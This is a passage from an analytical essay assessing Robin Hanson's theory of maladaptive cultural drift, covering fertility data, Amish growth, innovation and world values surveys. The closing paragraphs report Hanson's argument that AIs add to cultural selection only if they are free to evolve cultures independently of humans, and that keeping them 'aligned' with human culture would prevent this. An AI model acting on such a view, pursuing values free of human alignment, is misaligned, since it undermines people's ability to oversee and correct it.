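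Jim Rutt, a podcast host who used to run companies, blamed the decay on people inside a firm who serve their own interests. Hanson replied on The Jim Rutt Show that such people were there at the beginning too, so they can't explain why things get worse. The two agreed that selection helps explain the decay. A firm that survives ten years probably had an unusually good culture or unusual luck. If its culture was unusually good, most changes to it will be for the worse.

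Hanson infers that culture makes up most of a firm's value by subtracting the shares he attributes to tangible assets and strategy. Tangible assets such as buildings and machines account for about 10% of the value of large American firms, and he thinks strategy can't account for much more than another 10%. But the rest also includes patents, software and market positions that rivals can't easily attack. Cultural change doesn't always ruin a firm. A reader of Hanson's 2026 post *The End of Culture* described a company whose revenue grew from $800 million to $4 billion while aspects of its culture changed dramatically. The reader thought the company still worked because its incentives were sound.

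Another reader objected to the 2024 theory because it relies on selection among groups, which isn't always strong. Hanson's emphasis on conformity partly answers this. If each group punishes deviation, its members stay alike while the groups stay different, which leaves more variation among groups for selection to act on. But the theory still requires that peasant cultures often replaced one another, and Hanson gives no figures for how often they did.

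### Four conditions, then and now

*Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver can see and steer well enough for its speed and the bends ahead. Hanson thinks a culture likewise stays adaptive only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its environment and in the culture itself.

| Condition | Three centuries ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
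| Variety among cultures | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | One dominant elite world culture |
| Strength of selection | Frequent war, famine and epidemics | Health, wealth and peace, so cultures hardly ever die |
| Speed of environmental change | Population doubles about every thousand years | World economy doubles in less than twenty years |
| Internally driven change | Communities reluctant to change | Activists who win prestige by changing norms |

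Peasant communities were mostly self-sufficient, and each could ignore its neighbours' disapproval as long as it didn't defy the empire that ruled it. States then merged these communities into national cultures, as the historian Eugen Weber described for France in *Peasants into Frenchmen*. More recently, graduates of top universities around the world have begun attending the same meetings, taking interchangeable jobs in global organizations and favouring similar policies. Hanson calls the result a monoculture.

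Rutt thought the United States had two evenly matched cultures. Hanson answered that this was true in national politics, where everyone has one vote, but not in universities, the media, law or government agencies. He also thinks that people who say they welcome many cultures mostly mean food, clothes and holidays, and would not welcome different basic values about gender, family or religion. But Hanson may overstate how much variety there used to be. Two villages in Catholic Europe could have different dialects and costumes while following the same church's rules on marriage, which are the kind of norm he is worried about.

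Hanson argues that selection on cultures has weakened. Peasants lived so close to starvation that a single bad custom could destroy a community, and its neighbours would take the land. A rich country can survive many such mistakes. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

A norm can become harmful even if nobody changes it, because the environment changes. A custom that sons take up their fathers' trades may work for centuries while trades last that long, but it may fail within a lifetime if trades start to disappear sooner. Hanson's figures imply that the environment now changes at least fifty times as fast as it did in the past. His figure for the past fits the farming era as a whole better than the early eighteenth century, when world population was already growing faster than that.

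People have also become more eager to change their norms. In *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, Hanson says perhaps a handful of people are responsible for each major shift. They find a compelling alternative to an existing norm, and it usually spreads through a youth movement. The winners describe the result as progress. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that he has little confidence about whether any single change is good or bad, but guesses that a thousand of them together do harm. He contrasts this with industry, where companies test new products before selling them.

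### How the conditions combine

A toy model, which is not Hanson's, makes the mechanism more exact. Suppose we can place a norm on a scale, and that one point on the scale would be the most adaptive. The distance between the norm and that ideal point is the gap. Each generation, selection closes a fraction *s* of the gap, and then new changes add *k* to it:

next gap = (1 − s) × current gap + k

The gap stops growing when selection removes as much as the new changes add. This happens when s × gap = k, so the gap settles at k/s.

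| | k | s | Gap settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow change, strong selection | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fast change, strong selection | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Slow change, weak selection | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Fast change, weak selection | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |

If change is five times faster and selection is ten times weaker, the gap is fifty times larger. In this model, *k* includes both environmental and internally driven change, since either can move a norm away from the ideal. Variety affects *s*, because selection can favour one culture over another only if they differ. In a perfect monoculture, *s* would be zero however harsh life became, and the gap would grow forever.

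The gap would also open slowly. If a society moved from the first row to the last, its gap would grow from 2 to about 20 in four generations, or roughly a century, and to about 47 in twelve. A society could therefore do well for a hundred years after selection weakened and still face most of the trouble later. The numbers are invented, and the model doesn't show which row describes the modern world.

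### Random wandering and reversion to forager habits

In the toy model, every change pushes the norm in the same direction. Hanson thinks some cultural drift is like this and some is random.

Hanson gives Neolithic pottery styles and American baby names as examples of random drift. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) found that a simple model of random drift could explain why a few first names, pottery styles and patented technologies are very common and a great many are rare. But choosing one name over another puts parents at almost no disadvantage, so selection has little effect on names. A norm about how many children to have affects survival directly, so it may not change in the same way.

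Other drift is predictable, because it returns people to habits that culture had trained out of them. In *Culture Drift Predicts Decadence*, Hanson observes that babies are selfish, lazy and interested only in the present, that children become spoiled if adults don't train them, and that workers slack off without bosses or incentives. He thinks harsh conditions favoured cultures that pushed people to work and plan ahead, and that people slip back when the pressure eases. In *Wealth, Reason Weaken Culture*, he suggests that our DNA makes us lazy and short-sighted and that we learn from culture what to do instead, so people will do less if wealth weakens culture's influence.

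Hanson connects this to his older theory that rich people go back to forager ways. He thinks this is giving us more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and fertility. Many people would call several of these changes progress, and Hanson could agree and still call them maladaptive, because a society can become more peaceful and democratic while its population shrinks.

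Drift in a steady direction is much more dangerous than random drift when selection is weak. If changes of size 5 always push the same way and *s* is 0.05, the gap settles at 100. If each change is equally likely to push either way, many cancel out, and the typical gap is only about 16. The theory is therefore most worrying for norms that human nature pulls against, such as hard work.

Hanson earlier called value change a random walk but also predicted its direction. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, he says that culture is reverting to forager styles in some ways and wandering randomly in others, so the two claims no longer conflict.

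### Whether the changes could be sensible

People who welcome recent cultural changes could say that our deepest values haven't changed and we are only adjusting to new conditions. Trees drop their leaves in autumn because selection long ago favoured those that did, and perhaps humans have similar programs for living in cities or being rich. Hanson doubts this, because cultural evolution is too new to have produced many refined programs. He compares cultural evolution to early aeroplanes, which flew a few hundred miles per death, while modern ones fly ten billion. He also thinks such adjustments would be easier to predict, whereas nobody can say, for example, whether the world's elites will be for or against Israel in a few decades.

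They could also say that we are learning what our deepest values imply, as when people who believed in equality came to see that it ruled out slavery. Hanson replies in Quillette that learning should be unpredictable, because if you could foresee what you were about to learn, you would already believe it. He thinks many cultural changes are more predictable than learning would be.

These two replies are hard to reconcile because Hanson treats cultural change as both too unpredictable to be an adjustment to circumstances and too predictable to be learning. Each could be true of different changes, but then some of the unpredictable changes might be learning and some of the predictable ones might be sensible adjustments, so he would have to examine them case by case.

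His better argument against relying on learning is that selection acts on what people do, so it can't have tested implications of their values that they hadn't yet noticed. A medieval kingdom might have thrived while its priests taught that all souls were equal and its lords kept serfs. Its success would be little evidence that taking equality further is adaptive, even if doing so is right.

In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson considers one more possibility, that unconscious reasoning guides cultural change even if nobody can explain the results. He reads the research on cultural evolution as showing that humans copied one another before they could reason well. He thinks culture then changed so that people reasoned about the choices they could judge that way and copied others on the rest. Norms are among the hardest things to judge, so he expects that people still adopt them by copying.

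### The predicted decline

Hanson used to mock science fiction in which technology has hardly advanced after several centuries. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he admits that this mockery was misplaced. He now expects, by default, an economic decline and a pause in innovation that begin in about forty years and last several centuries. In spring 2023 he had predicted that economic and cultural change would speed up more than fiftyfold within about a century. He still sees some chance that human-level AI or much longer lifespans will come soon enough to prevent the decline.

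In Hanson's account, the decline begins with population. He says that births worldwide peaked in 2016 and that population will peak within a few decades. He expects innovation to fall even faster than population. When a commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* suspected him of assuming too simple a link between the two, Hanson replied that the best models and data do show innovation falling with population. He also expects governments to become less liberal, and thinks slavery might even return.

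Meanwhile, small, insular religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, would keep growing. A group that doubled every twenty years would become about 33,000 times larger in three centuries. Resisting new technology would put these groups at little disadvantage if nobody else was inventing much. Hanson compares them to the early Christians, who grew about as fast and took over the Roman Empire. He expects them to discard many of the values and innovations we care about, as the Christians discarded much of Roman culture.

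This would restore a more adaptive culture, but Hanson doesn't expect it to last. The new civilization would grow rich and peaceful, merge into another monoculture, honour its own cultural activists and start to drift again. He thinks the cycle could continue until people settle other stars, where long communication delays would keep cultures apart.

### Remedies and their costs

The narrowest remedy is for governments to pay parents. Hanson thinks large enough payments would raise fertility, and that governments could borrow the money at no cost or risk, presumably because the extra children would grow up to pay taxes. That sounds too optimistic, since governments would also be paying for many children whom parents would have had anyway. Hanson himself fears that elites would refuse to accept less gender equality, earlier marriage, shorter schooling and less intensive parenting. Higher fertility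 also would not directly correct the other norms he thinks are drifting, such as those behind excessive regulation or spending on medicine.

In Quillette, Hanson considers three broader remedies and thinks none is likely to work, though he says we should try. The conservative remedy is to return to the norms of a time when selection was strong and then stop changing them. This would end internally driven change, but the environment would keep changing, so the old norms would fit it less and less. People would also have to agree on which old values were deep.

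The totalitarian remedy would put leaders in strong control of culture. They would have to manage it much better than chief executives manage their companies, while looking after far more people and having less to gain from success. The remedy would also give governments the sort of control over change that Hanson feared a long reflection would bring.

The third is what he calls deep multiculturalism, in which societies with radically different values trade and share technology in peace. This would restore variety but not selection, since peaceful and prosperous societies could still survive their mistakes. It would also take more tolerance than most people have. In Hanson's Twitter polls on twelve kinds of diversity, "fundamental values" was the kind respondents most wanted reduced. In *Our Big Oops*, he adds that splitting the world into many insular groups would greatly slow innovation.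 He notes that more poverty, war and disease might strengthen selection, but they would obviously do severe harm.

By 2026 Hanson had set aside collapse and fragmentation as terrible or infeasible. In *The End of Culture*, he proposes that people steer culture deliberately instead of depending on selection, though they would first have to learn how. He suggests starting with companies, which could profit from keeping their cultures from decaying, and using prediction markets to track the decay.

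Steering a whole society would probably also take better government. One of Hanson's candidates is *futarchy*, his proposal that voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. Another is for-profit government, in which markets could estimate how well a group will survive and grow, and its leaders would earn more when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell. He thinks drift came mostly from capitalism changing some parts of life too fast for the others to keep up, so letting it run everything might solve the problem. He acknowledges that most people hate this idea, especially when it extends to having children.

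People would also have to want their culture to be adaptive, which Hanson considers the hardest part. He thinks it might work nearly as well to give large societies a concrete goal that a collapse would delay, such as having a million people living in space. Either way, people would have to change their values, and on his theory they mostly do that by copying prestigious people, whether or not the change is adaptive. His remedy therefore depends on at least one large change in values going in the right direction before anyone has learned how to direct such changes. He was still looking for an answer in October 2026, when he warned on Overcoming Bias that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than fragmentation and mass death.

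## The evidence for and against maladaptive cultural drift

Hanson's forecast that civilizations will keep rising and falling depends on claims about birth rates, insular religious groups and a single world culture. The evidence for these claims varies greatly in strength and is strongest for birth rates.

### How far fertility has fallen

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to maintain its size in the long run, and more than half of all countries are below that. The UN expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and gives an 80% probability that the peak will come before 2100.

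The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the peak will come much sooner. In an abstract included in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde explains in AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* that the world needs about 2.2 births per woman to replace its population, because more girls die young in poorer countries and some parents there abort female fetuses. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the two economists expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They found that 37 countries had recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

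Some of the lowest rates are in countries that are neither rich nor secular. The last column below divides each rate by 2.1 to show roughly how large the next generation would be relative to this one if the rate lasted.

| Country | Births per woman | Next generation, if the parents' is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea (2025) | 0.80 | 38 |
| Singapore (2025) | 0.87 | 41 |
| Colombia | 1.06 | 50 |
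| Iran | 1.44 | 69 |
| Turkey | 1.48 | 70 |
| United States (2025) | 1.57 | 75 |

The American figure is a Wall Street Journal calculation that To Vima carried. CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) reports that American births fell by only 1% in 2025, to about 3.6 million. China's fell by 17% in the same year, to 7.92 million, according to RTÉ's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026).

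South Korea's birth rate has risen for two years, and The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) describes this as a possible turning point. KIHASA, a Korean research institute, explains the 2024 rise less hopefully. More women had reached their early thirties, and couples may have been catching up on marriages and births they had postponed during the pandemic, and such catching up can raise the rate only temporarily.

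Hanson's claim that population will peak within a few decades therefore fits the two economists' forecast but not the UN's.

### Norms or costs

Hanson blames low fertility largely on norms, such as those favouring late marriage, long schooling and intensive parenting. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered housing and childcare costs, income, women's education and urbanisation, and concluded that none of them accounts for the pattern. Fertility has lately fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They conjectured that the cause is "modernity itself", which makes it more expensive to have a third child and less expensive to have none. Tyler Cowen, who posted their abstract, suspected that birth control mattered more, since people in many places have only slowly gained real access to it.

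In 1985, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, pioneers of research on cultural evolution, proposed a mechanism similar to Hanson's. Teachers, managers and officials influence the young, and people often get such jobs by spending years on education when they could have been raising children. Young people who imitate them may pick up a preference for small families as well as ambition. The preference can then spread even though the people who hold it have fewer children.

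Heidi Colleran and her colleagues studied 22 high-fertility communities in Poland and reported in 2014 that a community's average education affected family size more than a woman's own education did. Less educated women had fewer children than expected if they lived among well-educated neighbours. This is hard to explain if couples decide only by what they can afford, so it supports Hanson's view that people copy norms about family size. It doesn't show that weaker selection made those norms maladaptive.

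Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and found a pattern that fits poorly with Hanson's account. The component common to all the countries peaked in 1978, and separate national trends, 219 of them negative, now drive fertility down. If a single world elite were changing everyone's norms at once, we would expect a strong common component. Hanson could answer that the same norms reach different countries at different times, which would look like separate trends.

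It is also hard to think of a cause of low fertility that would count against Hanson's theory, because the theory covers changes in the environment as well as in norms. If the cause were expensive housing or cheap contraceptives, he could say that culture has failed to adapt to them. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, after its fertility fell to a record low. Aris treats the country as evidence that money doesn't help. But nobody knows how low the rate would be without the payments, and Hanson thinks large enough payments would work.

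### Whether large families will reverse the decline

If children resemble their parents in how many children they have, low fertility should eventually correct itself. Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this resemblance into a population model in 2019. In their model, people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so fertility in rich countries rises again and world population grows larger than the UN expected.

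An example with invented numbers shows how much future fertility depends on whether children keep their parents' habits. Suppose 5% of people average four children and the rest average 1.4, for an overall rate of 1.53. If all children follow their parents' habits, the rate reaches 2.18 after two generations and 2.83 after three. If half the children from large families adopt the majority's habits, it reaches only 1.67 after three.

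The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade ago. That doesn't refute Collins and Page, because the upward effect on fertility they describe takes generations, but it suggests that whatever is lowering fertility is stronger for now. Their effect should be greatest in groups where nearly all the children stay.

### How long the Amish would need

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026. They average five or more children per family, and at least 85% of the children join the church as adults. The college says that the population doubles about every 20 years, the figure Hanson uses, but its own numbers imply slightly slower growth. At the average rate since 2017, the population would double in about 22 years. At the latest year's rate, it would take about 28, though a single year's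 estimate may be off.

The Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews, are growing faster. The Israel Democracy Institute counted about 1.4 million of them in Israel in 2024. The population was growing by about 4% a year, a rate that doubles it in less than 18 years.

When the Amish would outnumber everyone else also depends on how many other people there will be. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) gives projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. His central scenario has a world population of about 4.2 billion in 2300, and the others range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Using these figures as the number of non-Amish gives the following waiting times in years.

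| Everyone else | Doubling every 20 years | Every 22 years | Every 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 224 | 247 | 314 |
| 4.2 billion | 266 | 292 | 372 |
| 15 billion | 302 | 333 | 423 |

The arithmetic behind Hanson's "few centuries" is therefore correct. The result barely depends on how many other people there are, because fifteen times as many people would add only about four doublings. Counting Israel's Haredim together with the Amish would make the date roughly forty years earlier.

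The projection depends far more on whether this growth can last. A couple with five children, 85% of whom stay Amish, leaves 4.25 Amish children, so the group slightly more than doubles in a generation. With the same family size, it would grow by a quarter if half the children stayed and stop growing if 40% did.

Population growth could lower the Amish birth rate or the share who stay Amish. Elizabethtown College lists affordable farmland and rural isolation among the reasons the Amish start new settlements, and both would be scarce in a country with a hundred million Amish. The Amish also sell to the surrounding society and use its hospitals, and as a majority they would have to provide much more for themselves. French Catholics in Quebec had very large families for generations, then fell below replacement fertility within about a decade in the 1960s and early 1970s.

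A group's descendants may also abandon its culture. A participant in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* suggested that some Amish will rediscover liberal values, split off and eventually become the majority. The Mayflower Puritans were also insular and had many children. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, mentions an estimate that 10% of Americans descend from them, but few of those descendants live like Puritans.

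We can't use KC's scenarios to judge whether insular groups will take over, because the scenarios assume that fertility rates gradually converge across countries and educational groups. Hanson's forecast depends on the differences lasting.

### The comparison with early Christianity

Hanson says that the early Christians grew about as fast as the Amish do. The sociologist Rodney Stark's estimates in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) support this. Stark starts with 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and assumes growth of 40% per decade, which doubles their number in just under 21 years. That gives about 6.3 million by the year 300, or a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, and about 34 million by 350, or more than half. Stark chose the growth rate to connect a plausible starting number to what historians believed about the fourth century.

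The Christians grew differently, however. Stark thinks they had more children than pagans and survived epidemics better, but grew mostly by converting friends and relatives. He argues that a movement can keep growing this way only if its members stay in close touch with outsiders. The Amish keep mostly apart from outsiders. A few outsiders have joined them, but almost all their growth comes from births.

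A movement that spreads by conversion takes in people who already know the old society's trades, laws and literature, and Christians kept a good deal of Roman culture. If insular groups grew while everyone else dwindled, they might keep less of modern culture. Christianity also gained an emperor's support while Christians were still a small minority, so its rise is a poor guide to how long a group would need to become dominant through births alone.

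### Whether fewer people would stop innovating

Hanson also expects innovation to nearly stop. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this the weakest part of his argument. Hanson relies on growth models, such as those of the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas depend on how many people are looking for them. If the number of researchers shrank by 1% a year forever, all their future work would equal only 100 years of research at the present level. Jones writes that his results "are not a forecast".

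In KC's central scenario, population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, or about 0.43% a year. If researchers stayed a constant share of the population and the decline continued at that rate, research would decline gradually, and the total done after 2100 would equal about 230 years of research at the 2100 level. In the same scenario, population falls by only 2.4% between its peak around 2080 and 2100, so it is hard to see why innovation would pause about forty years from now, as Hanson expects.

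Boyd doubts that population matters so much for modern science. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he says that universities and similar institutions have made innovation depend less on population size than it did in villages, and that he would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson replied that Boyd was mistaken, "probably from not knowing relevant economics literatures." The essay suggests that innovation could also decline for another reason, because modern innovation came from one unusual culture, industrial Britain's, and the world is drifting away from it.

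The essay also argues that Hanson is too pessimistic about whether cheap human-level AI will arrive in time to keep innovation going. This objection has grown stronger as AI systems have begun to do research. But it doesn't affect the rest of his theory, since a society could keep innovating while its norms got worse.

### Whether the world has one culture

The best data on values seem to contradict Hanson's claim of a monoculture. The World Values Survey has questioned representative samples of adults in seven waves since 1981. Researchers measured how far apart countries' average answers were on the 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave. They included 406,185 respondents from the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* reports that cultures became more different from the 1980s to 2020.

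Countries' average answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions, and most of all on those about personal freedom. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In Australia, the share of people who thought obedience important for children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

Some countries diverged while moving in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. If poorer or more traditional countries are following the same path more slowly, they could still catch up. Most of the divergence had happened by the fifth wave, and it has since levelled off. But acceptance of these freedoms hardly changed on average in the Asian and African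 countries surveyed, so a shared path is far from certain. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, which suggests several regional cultures rather than one.

Hanson's claim is about elites, though, and national averages reveal little about elite views. Suppose the elite make up 5% of each of two countries, and at first their views are similar to those of everyone else in their country. Half of the first country accepts divorce, as does 40% of the second. Thirty years later, 90% of both elites accept it, but only 70% of other people in the first country and 35% in the second do. The gap between the elites has disappeared, but the gap between the national averages has grown from 10 percentage points to 33.

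People with more education tend to hold values closer to those of Americans, whichever country they live in, which is some evidence for this picture. A direct test would compare the values of judges, professors and senior officials across countries over time. Even if their values had converged, Hanson would need to show that they control the norms everyone else lives by. If they don't, cultural selection could still act on the differences among ordinary people.

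Countries have become more alike in fertility, the norm that matters most to Hanson's theory. Iranians and Americans disagree about a great deal, but both now have fewer than 1.6 children per woman. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, the journalist Derek Thompson points out that Tokyo has a higher fertility rate than Mexico City, Bogotá or Santiago. One world culture may have spread small families, or different cultures may have responded to modern life in the same way. We can't tell which from the survey. It also began in 1981, too late to show how much variety the world lost when peasant communities were absorbed into nations.

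### Whether "drift" is the right word

Biologists use "drift" to mean change by chance, which is strongest in small populations. If half the copies of a gene in a village of 50 people are one variant, drift will typically shift that share by about 5 percentage points in a generation. Among 5 million people, the shift will typically be less than 0.02 points. In this sense, each of the hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures should have drifted much more than one enormous modern culture.

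Hanson has a partial answer, because he thinks a handful of people start each major change in norms. If billions of people copy a few, chance events among those few can affect everyone. But he also counts activist campaigns and a predictable return to forager habits as cultural drift, and neither is random.

His theory is closer to what biologists call relaxed selection. A participant in the discussion of his talk compared it to mutations that accumulate and cause a loss of function. By this analogy, a culture gets worse at achieving whatever it values. Our distant ancestors lost the ability to make vitamin C, probably because they ate so much fruit that the loss did no harm. Much later, that loss killed sailors on long voyages. Similarly, a norm that does little damage in a rich, peaceful society could become dangerous when conditions change.

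Another objection is that ideas still compete, perhaps more fiercely than ever. A slogan or a style of parenting spreads only if people notice and copy it, and most fail. But this selection now favours ideas that spread easily, whether or not they help the people who hold them. When children learned mostly from their parents, an idea that led people to have fewer children also lost its main way of spreading. Now that children learn so much from teachers, friends and the media, such an idea can spread anyway. This fits Boyd and Richerson's account, and Hanson would probably accept it, since he blames much cultural change on contests for status. Selection for ease of spreading describes his worry more exactly than "drift" does, because it explains why norms would move toward low fertility in particular.

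Some of the changes also look like improvements that people had good reasons to make. The birth rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 fell by 7% in 2025, to a record low. Worldwide, about 340,000 babies in 2024 had mothers younger than 15, and the UN describes the effects on the mothers' and children's health as serious. It estimates that if girls under 18 stopped having children, the population of sub-Saharan Africa in 2054 would be 3.8% smaller than it now projects. By Hanson's definition, a norm against such births might count as maladaptive if it reduced long-run growth, yet very few people would want to reverse it. Some people see cultural change as learning, and Hanson replies that it is too predictable for that. But people could predict this change because the reasons for it are so clear.

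Fertility is also only one example, and Hanson's theory implies that many other norms are getting worse. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggests rising loneliness, drug addiction and mental illness as possible signs. Nobody has drawn up a list of norms in advance and checked how many have become more harmful to the societies that hold them. Without such a list, people can easily notice the failures and overlook norms that have improved, such as those against smoking indoors or driving drunk.

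### How well the evidence supports each claim

| Claim | Evidence | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility is close to replacement or below it | Well supported | Better birth records in poorer countries |
| People copy family size from those around them | Well supported | Studies like the Polish one in more countries |
| Norms explain low fertility better than costs or contraception do | Contested | Places where costs fell sharply but norms stayed the same |
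| A shrinking population will nearly halt innovation | Contested | Research output in countries that are already shrinking |
| Elites everywhere now share one culture | Contested | Repeated surveys of elites in many countries |
| Insular groups can keep doubling for centuries | Untested | Amish and Haredi retention as the groups grow |
| Selection among peasant cultures kept their norms adaptive | Untested | Records of how often communities died out and others replaced them |
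| Most shared norms are becoming maladaptive | Untested | A list of norms chosen before anyone knows how they turn out |

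## Whether accepting alien values fits with fearing cultural drift

If Hanson is right about cultural drift, groups like the Amish will dominate the world in a few centuries and will have discarded much of what his readers care about. He dreads this, yet he has spent years telling people who dread a future run by AIs that descendants always abandon their ancestors' ideals and that we should mostly accept it. At first it is hard to see why this advice applies to AIs but not to groups like the Amish.

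In "Betrayed by Culture", a post quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson says he now sees his culture as broken and "can't stay loyal" to it. In *My Politics* (2026), a list of his positions, he says his main request is to save cherished parts of our culture from the civilizations that will replace it. He asked three language models about this aim, and their answers all described it as now taboo, partly because it looks like wanting to control future people. In 2012 he had himself complained about people who wanted that much control over their descendants' values.

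One reader saw a tension between preserving the old culture and introducing new technology. Hanson replied that he wants to allow a lot of change while preserving some cherished things. Another reader objected that Hanson can't tell people to abandon old values because evolution disfavours them, and then resist an ongoing change to protect his own.

### Adaptiveness as the standard

Hanson reconciles accepting alien values with fearing cultural drift by judging a lineage on whether it stays adaptive, however little it resembles us. In *Our Big Oops*, he imagines someone who doesn't mind behaving maladaptively as long as it serves other goals. He answers that "maladaptive lineages go away," so they can't achieve anything in the long run.

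On this reading, Hanson changed his forecast but not his values. In 2023 he assumed that competition would keep shaping our descendants, so they would be strange but able to thrive. He now thinks selection has largely stopped correcting shared norms, so people can end up with values that are both strange and ruinous. A farmer might be sad that one son gave up farming to write software and another gave it up for heroin, but he could consistently accept the first choice and fight the second.

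Hanson's recent statements mostly fit this. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview recorded about ten years after *The Age of Em* came out, he says he has little stake in the future sharing his cultural values. He mainly wants humanity to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent, as long as its members find their lives about as happy or meaningful as most humans in history have. He also says he is no longer eager for faster change and would rather have "reliable change", in which humanity overcomes whatever obstacles it meets at each doubling of its capacity.

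The table sorts some possible futures by his standard.

| | Adaptive | Maladaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar values | A reformed version of our culture that keeps growing | A society that freezes today's values |
| Strange values | Competing ems or AIs; a world of Amish | Our own culture after more centuries of drift |

The standard explains why Hanson welcomes the ems and fears both futures on the right. But it doesn't explain why he minds the Amish, who are about as adaptive as any group alive. The same difficulty arises in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson's interview with The Trajectory for a series about which minds deserve to steer the future after us. According to the host's summary, Hanson warns that unless we change course radically, our world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive successor will replace it. If being adaptive were enough to make a successor worthy,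 he should welcome this outcome.

He minds partly because he expects the successor to get rich and drift too. In *Your Conscience Is Not a Moral Oracle* he adds that our descendants would suffer in the troughs between civilizations and might never reach the stars. This complaint is still about adaptiveness, but over a longer period.

His other reason is partiality. He says in *My Politics* that he would most like to save open intellectual inquiry, and that he values future AIs as our main descendants. An AI trained on libraries and physics papers inherits more of what a university economist has to pass on than an Amish child who leaves school after the eighth grade does. An Amish bishop, who wants to preserve different things, could accept Hanson's whole theory and still be fairly optimistic about the next three centuries.

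Hanson can therefore consistently accept descendants with alien values and fear cultural drift, but only because he cares about some particular things as well as survival. Grace and Mowshowitz also cared about particular things when they argued with him in 2023. He can still object that they want to pass on too many things or worry about the wrong descendants, but he can't dismiss their wish to pass on particular things, because he now shares it.

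### How digital minds could restore selection

Hanson hopes that *digital minds*, meaning ems and human-level AIs, could end cultural drift. They could also do the work that a shrinking human population would leave undone, so the population's fall would no longer halt innovation. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that we have a bit over half a century's worth of progress, at past rates, left to create them. He then asks how well their cultures would meet the conditions for staying adaptive.

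Hanson expects selection to become much stronger. Unless regulation limited how fast people could copy digital minds, or "ems", wages would soon fall to subsistence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each em earns 100 a day and costs 97 to run. A group whose customs waste 1 per em each day can still save for more copies, while a rival group whose customs waste 5 can't pay its bills and shrinks. But if an em cost only 20 to run, both groups could keep their customs for centuries, much as rich countries can now.

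Hanson writes that digital minds could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did. A commenter asked whether a virtual world could easily prevent these, especially disease. Perhaps it could, but poverty alone would create enough selection for his argument, and cheap copying would cause poverty. A government could prevent poverty too by limiting copies, but selection would then weaken again.

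The other conditions are less promising. Cheaper travel and communication would push digital minds toward a single culture, although groups might handle the transition from humans differently, creating some variety. Hanson sees no reason why minds made in our image would like cultural activists less than we do. Digital minds would also live through much faster change, in an economy that might double every few months.

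Stronger selection might not offset this. In the toy model of norms, fast change and weak selection left a gap of 100 between a norm and the most adaptive one. Selection ten times as strong would cut the gap to 10, but if change also became five times faster, the gap would still be 50.

Hanson has changed his mind about how much AI could help with cultural drift. In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, his first post proposing more capitalism as a remedy for drift, he lists AIs and ems among the options that could "at best supplement" his main three, because they strengthen selection without directly fixing the rest of the problem. He is more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, which builds on that remedy, because he thinks most people would hate to let capitalism run families and governments but seem fairly willing to let it run the world of AIs. In May 2026, in *The Past and Future of Good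 and Evil*, he again said that human-level AI doesn't directly solve drift, though he took some hope from capitalists making and owning it.

### Why digital minds would need their own cultures

Fierce competition among digital minds wouldn't do much to correct cultural drift if they all had to keep human norms. If a thousand AI companies had to train every worker to follow the same rulebook, the best would grow and the worst would go bankrupt, but the rulebook wouldn't change. Hanson therefore says in *Our Big Oops* that AIs would add to cultural selection only if they were free to evolve cultures independently of ours.

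Hanson thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs too much and give them rights that protect them from capitalism, as many laws protect humans. They could also prevent it if they hate and fear AIs too much and force them to stay "aligned" with human culture. He hopes people will instead see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic."

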